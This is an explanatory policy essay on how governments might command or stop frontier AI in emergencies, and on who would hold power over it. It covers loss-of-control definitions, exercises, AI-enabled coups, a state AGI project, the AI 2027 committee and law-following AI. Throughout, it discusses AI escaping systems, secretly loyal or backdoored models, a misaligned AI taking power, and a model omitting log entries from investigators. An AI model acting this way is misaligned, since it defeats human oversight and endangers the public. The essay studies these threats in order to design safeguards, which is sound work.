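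On 3 December administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety in September. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, identifies the government's side as the Super Intelligence Force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of their models by the end of December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. These steps could improve detection, the first of the white paper's six levels. CNA reports no deadlines concerning how a company would receive an emergency order or how fast it would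 have to respond.

Some emergencies would also require contacting the Chinese government, because an American order cannot stop a copy of an AI system running in China. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

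The channel could be most useful for explaining a government's actions. If American agencies suddenly shut data centres and blocked foreign traffic during a blackout, Chinese officials might suspect preparations for an attack, as the KGB did when it collected reports of lit office windows. A call could correct that impression if the person who answered had the authority to pass the message on. The White House's account of the 3 December meeting, as CNA reported it, dealt with the American companies and left the channel's progress unclear.

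### Plans and exercises

In 2025 Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often works for the American government, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They defined loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues later adopted that definition. The RAND researchers found that governments and companies lacked a shared understanding of such incidents. They recommended agreeing in advance on warning signs, who must alert whom, and how to contain a system.

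An agreed definition of loss of control matters because the white paper anticipates disagreement over whether it has happened at all. Suppose a company's engineers think an unexplained login is a bug, and a cyber agency thinks it is the first sign of an escape. Unless both accepted a threshold beforehand, they will argue over whether the login counts as loss of control while the system keeps running.

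Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* discusses incident-reporting proposals in Congress, including a seven-day limit for reports to a federal department, which would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Those limits suit a law meant to help officials learn from past incidents rather than stop one that is under way. The proposed British shutdown amendment partly addresses how to stop a system, since it would make data centres install equipment and hold drills.

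The American government has rehearsed some of the early steps of an emergency response. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend their networks, held the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, in which participants talked through how they would respond to an invented crisis. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours on a cyber incident that involved an AI system. A second exercise that September used a case from financial services. The agency drew on both for a voluntary guide, published in January 2025, on what information companies should share and with whom. The exercises were about sharing information, so they did not test whether a company would obey an order to stop a model.

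In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on Los Angeles whose source was unclear. Their plans depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own, and RAND concluded that the government needed faster ways to identify who or what was responsible. The same uncertainty would affect which of the six levels officials chose. They might use the channel to Beijing if they blamed a foreign state, but go to a judge if they blamed a runaway AI system on rented machines.

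Tabletop exercises are good at finding missing steps. If no player knows which official can order a data centre to shut down its generators, the organizers can fix that gap before a real emergency. The players' decisions are weaker evidence of how people would act in one, because the players don't face the consequences. An adviser can agree to switch off a hospital's AI service without harming patients, and a company's representative can promise to cooperate without having to explain it to customers. Former officials may also be calmer in an exercise than current officials would be in an emergency.

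Unannounced tests could measure a little more. An agency could call Company A at 3 a.m. and time how long it takes to reach an engineer who can suspend a practice copy of the model. The engineer would know within a minute or two that the copy was only for practice, so the agency would still not know whether she would suspend the real model if she thought the order was a mistake.

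## Arguments about who would hold power over government-controlled AI

An engineer can delay an order if she is the only person on site who can carry it out. If AI systems take over her work, and later the work of officials and soldiers, a leader will need fewer people's cooperation. Some researchers fear that a leader could then escape the usual checks on power. Others still want the government to command the most powerful systems, because they trust company executives even less.

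### Ruling without supporters

A president who tries to seize power illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to issue orders and technicians to keep the networks running, and any of them may refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

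Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that AI could remove a check on rulers' power. Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, and those people could stop them by refusing together. AI that matches human experts could do much of these people's work, and armed drones and robots could eventually replace soldiers. Whoever controls the training of these systems can try to decide whose instructions they follow, so a leader could replace people who might refuse orders with machines that would obey.

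A head of government could seize power openly by replacing officials and officers with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could also secretly train a model to serve that person while it appeared to serve everyone, and the armed forces might then install it. Or a small group could keep the best model for itself and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy until no rival could resist.

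If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody talks is about 0.5 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to 59 percent. Real plotters influence one another, so 0.5 percent is probably too low, but a smaller group would still find it much easier to keep the secret.

A plot that relies on copies of one AI model instead of people loses the check of independent judgment, and adding more copies does not restore it. A thousand officers may reach different decisions about the same order, but copies of one model will mostly respond alike. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders, the leader will have almost no staff for the plot, but if somebody has removed the refusals, nearly all the copies will comply.

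### What would make the argument fail

The historical premise is the best supported. Small groups of officers have taken over countries, but they succeeded because the rest of the army and the civil service went along. If a few plotters could always seize power without that support, AI would add little to the danger.

Whether AI can replace enough people is less certain. The US Army's experience with the Maven targeting system suggests that large reductions are already possible in some staff work. But controlling a parliament building requires a physical presence, and a robot army would take factories, money and probably years to build. Legislators would have time to notice and refuse the budget, unless they had already approved the robots for a war. Still, the argument only requires AI to do enough of the work that the people who remain cannot block the rest.

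The leader also has to trust the system. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power makes it easier for a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, to take power for itself. A plotter who uses AI to escape control by other people cannot easily rely on people to control the AI. This risk should deter a careful leader, but everyone else could lose power whether the leader or the AI took control.

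Exclusive access to an AI system does not bring someone to power if rivals have similar systems. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a few companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and a hypothetical race in which two competitors are only a month behind the leader. Such competition makes it harder for one person to have sole access to the best system. A government that took over the leading company and requisitioned its rivals' chips would remove that protection, even if it acted only to deal with an emergency.

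The four kinds of command therefore carry different risks. Priority access leaves other customers with the same model, though they may wait longer for answers, while a takeover can give the leader sole use of it. Removing restrictions is most dangerous on a closed network, where nobody outside the government can see what the model is doing.

The last premise is that courts and legislatures could not stop the leader in time. They depend on people to enforce their decisions. When investigators tried to arrest Yoon on 3 January 2025, his guards blocked them for more than five hours. Twelve days later most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators detained him. Machines that obeyed only Yoon might have kept blocking the arrest. The premise would fail if replacing the guards with machines took long enough for a court to intervene, or if the police had equally capable machines of their own.

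### The case for a government project

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the best-known case for state command. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to be leading the development of superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, by 2027 or 2028. The companies might keep their legal form and work for the government much as Boeing does, or merge into a joint venture. He presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also argued that government leadership would be safer than leaving the work to private laboratories.

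Aschenbrenner's main argument concerns the chain of command. If superintelligence is a decisive weapon, a private chief executive who controls it could overthrow the government. Democracies already put their armed forces under elected leaders, and courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain those leaders. He contrasts these old institutions with the special boards of AI companies, which he says collapsed at their first test. He was probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days.

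He also argues that only a government can protect the weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, through vetting, monitoring and guards at the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case more bluntly, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. It cites a congressional advisory commission's recommendation of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Aschenbrenner adds that competing companies would struggle to slow down together if tests gave worrying results, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use a few months of it to work on safety.

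The democratic argument for government control applies even without superintelligence. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An executive who decides which wars a model may be used in is making public policy without a public mandate. The Department of War used this argument against Anthropic in 2026, and the officials' other motives are not enough reason to dismiss it.

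### Objections to state command

Aschenbrenner's reasoning about coups by company heads also applies to presidents. He writes in a footnote that a company head could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. But he relies on generals to refuse illegal orders from a president, and AI could also replace the staff and soldiers who now make a general's refusal effective.

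He could reply that a president still faces Congress, courts and elections. He expects Congress to have a role and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and thinks the country should not repeat this. These proposals answer part of the objection, but he also wants researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, so legislators would need special access to learn what the president was asking the system to do. Voters would know even less, and a crisis might begin and end between elections.

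The risk that model weights will be stolen does not by itself justify full government command. Government guards can protect a data centre, and government specialists can search for spies, without an official deciding what the model may do. A government that also wants a single chain of command has to justify that separately.

Aschenbrenner concedes that a government project might be incompetent, recalling that the American committee on uranium first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000. He argues that startups would be worse, because the crisis will move too fast for ordinary regulation. Lawfare objected that even a decade's delay in superintelligence would change the right policy, and Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might suit slower progress. The American government had not merged the laboratories by early December 2026, but his prediction could still come true, since he gave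 it until 2028.

Leaving control with companies is also dangerous, because a chief executive could build a hidden loyalty into a model as easily as an official could, and perhaps more easily. Companies can check one another while several have comparable models, but that check would disappear if one company's models became far better than the rest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a government project and considers what would make it safer, which is useful even to people who would prefer that no such project existed.

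### The committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how command might end up with a small group of executives and officials. Its authors invented the story to make their forecasts concrete, so it is not evidence of what governments will do.

In the story, a leaked memo reveals that the most capable model built by OpenBrain, a fictional company, may be working against its developers. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. The committee then votes six to four to slow down.

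In the story, the president uses the Defense Production Act to protect OpenBrain's lead over China by effectively shutting down the advanced AI projects of five American competitors and selling most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. The real act no longer contains a general power to requisition property, so a court might well reject such an order. But the competitors' leaders in the story have agreed to support the change in return for concessions, including a part in the project. No company has a reason to sue, so the law's limits have no effect.

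The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve changes to the document that governs the models' behaviour. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of all interactions with the models, so that nobody can secretly ask a model for help in plotting against the others.

These rules protect the members from one another, but they give no legislator, judge or voter a way to overrule the committee. *AI 2027*'s summary calls this ending a "Committee takeover". In the summary, the superintelligence gives the committee excellent advice on furthering its goals, and the world does well because the members mostly use their power benevolently. *AI 2027* does not recommend this ending, and says in another note that its writers hope the events it describes do not happen. By July 2026, the group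 behind *AI 2027* wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Such scenarios can show which conditions matter. If the committee's members hold all the power even when everyone follows its rules, better compliance will not solve the problem, and someone outside the committee needs a say. The coup argument also identifies facts that an observer can check, such as how many companies have comparable models and how many people a leader would need to stage a coup.

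Neither argument can show how likely a coup is. *AI 2027* team members put the chance that a company head uses AI to become a dictator, if humans avoid losing control to AI, between 2 and 20 percent. Their estimates span a tenfold range even though they share many assumptions, and there are no past cases to test the estimates against. A legislature can justify a safeguard with few drawbacks even at 2 percent, but it would need a better estimate before accepting one that could delay the response to every blackout.

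### More than one signature

Requiring two people to authorize an order can delay it by only a few minutes if a second official is always on call, or by hours if the agency has to wake a minister whose phone is off. The nuclear two-person rule is fast because the second officer only confirms that the order is genuine. An official who also has to judge whether the order is lawful and sensible needs more time and some knowledge of the system.

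The rule constrains the leader only if the second person can safely refuse. A deputy whom the leader can dismiss immediately offers little protection. In the *AI 2027* committee, a president who controlled every official would still need all the executives to agree to any change that requires every member's approval. If the committee were split evenly between officials and executives, he would need only one executive to win a majority vote.

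An emergency exception could easily undo the rule. If the leader may act alone when the second official does not answer within ten minutes, the leader's staff can call an old number and wait. A better exception would cover only orders that are easy to reverse, such as moving idle chips to an agency, and would cancel them automatically if the second signature did not arrive within an hour. Like Ackerman's renewal rule, this would end the power unless someone acted to continue it. Automatic cancellation works poorly for an attack on a computer, because the damage remains after the order lapses.

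### Logs that outsiders can read

Logging an order hardly delays it, because software writes the log automatically. To make the log hard to alter, the system can give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes one entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. The leader's office could recalculate all the fingerprints, so a court, a legislature and the company should each hold a copy of the log that the others cannot change.

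Logs constrain people who expect a later investigation, but they do little against a leader who expects to control the investigators or who runs a separate copy of the model with logging switched off. The logs would also have too many entries for people to search without AI. If investigators used the model under investigation, it might leave out the entries they were looking for.

In an emergency, a leader could plausibly say that the logs contain secrets and that nobody else may see them until the danger has passed. Legislators could allow a delay in reading the logs while still requiring copies to be delivered on time. This would prevent an official from secretly altering the evidence, even if the official could postpone an investigation.

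### Access for legislatures and courts

Legislatures and courts need to know what a government asks a model to do, and they may also need access to the model itself. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that AI projects share their best systems with several groups and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A legislative committee with its own copy could check whether a model gives the advice that a minister attributes to it, and the opposition would have AI help as good as the leader's.

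Giving a committee access to the model need not delay an order if the committee watches while the agency acts. Waiting for the committee's consent would take hours or days, a delay that is reasonable for a permanent change to a model but probably not for a defence against an attack in progress. Sharing access also makes theft and leaks more likely, because more people handle the system. A court or committee could reduce this risk by using the model on a secure computer that it controls but cannot copy the weights from.

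Giving outsiders access to the system constrains both the executive and the company, since either might misdescribe it. A judge with a technical expert and access to the delivered system might have rejected within a day the Department of War's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. But if the government can suspend access whenever it declares an emergency, outsiders will be unable to inspect the system when they most need to.

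### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out computer tasks as well as human experts, be built to serve their users only within the law, especially when they do government work. The article calls agents that break the law whenever doing so benefits their masters "AI henchmen". Civil servants and soldiers can refuse at least some unlawful orders, and the proposal is meant to keep this protection when software replaces them.

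The article illustrates the danger with an invented election in 2032, in which a president is losing to a senator. Her AI advisers can pass her orders directly to military units, a system planners created in case she could not reach the defence secretary in a crisis. She uses it to order a team of hacking agents to kill the senator, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. No human officer has a chance to object, because the emergency channel bypasses the people who would otherwise have had to pass on the order. Law-following agents would be the only remaining check.

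Agents that refuse illegal orders constrain everyone who commands them, including the president. Refusing a plainly illegal order takes seconds. Harder cases may need a human lawyer, and *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that consulting one on every legal question would make the agents much less efficient. The paper expects AI to become good enough at legal reasoning to make these consultations unnecessary in most cases. It also allows agents to take some legal risk, because an agent that refused whenever it had any doubt would be of little use in a blackout.

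The law is often least clear in an emergency. In April 1952, an agent ordered to help run the seized steel mills would have found that the president claimed constitutional authority and that no court had ruled against him. In 2026, two federal courts disagreed about whether the government had lawfully excluded Anthropic. *AI 2027* suggests training military systems to follow their best interpretation of the law in a constitutional crisis, or to stay out and leave the matter to human forces. Staying out can still decide the outcome if one side is relying on the machines to defend it.

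Someone must also decide whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that harsh interrogation methods were legal, and the department withdrew the opinion two years later. An agent that deferred to the president's lawyers would have accepted the advice until then. An agent that deferred only to courts might have no ruling to follow if it had to act before a court could hear the case.

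*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on intent or assume human limits. Some actions are harmless when one person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer may lawfully read a stranger's public posts, but an agency that uses a model to read and cross-reference everyone's posts is doing something close to mass surveillance. An AI agent that follows the law could still help with such surveillance if no statute forbids it, which was Amodei's reason for refusing to rely on "all lawful uses".

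Scholars are still working out the details of law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) critically evaluates both the legal analogies and whether developers could build such systems. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power. Passing a test would offer some assurance, but a model secretly loyal to a particular person might obey the law until that person ordered it not to.

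The Department of War asked Anthropic only for lawful uses, so in principle it should accept a model that follows the law. But under the appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate", the department might also treat a supplier's training a model to refuse unlawful orders as a security risk, particularly when the department and the supplier disagree about what is lawful.

An emergency exception could instruct the model to follow any order that the president certifies as necessary. The model would then obey the person whom the safeguard was meant to restrain. Retraining could achieve the same result without an announced exception, so O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal also needs a rule about who may change the model. Requiring a second signature is easier to justify for retraining than for an urgent order, because retraining is slow anyway.
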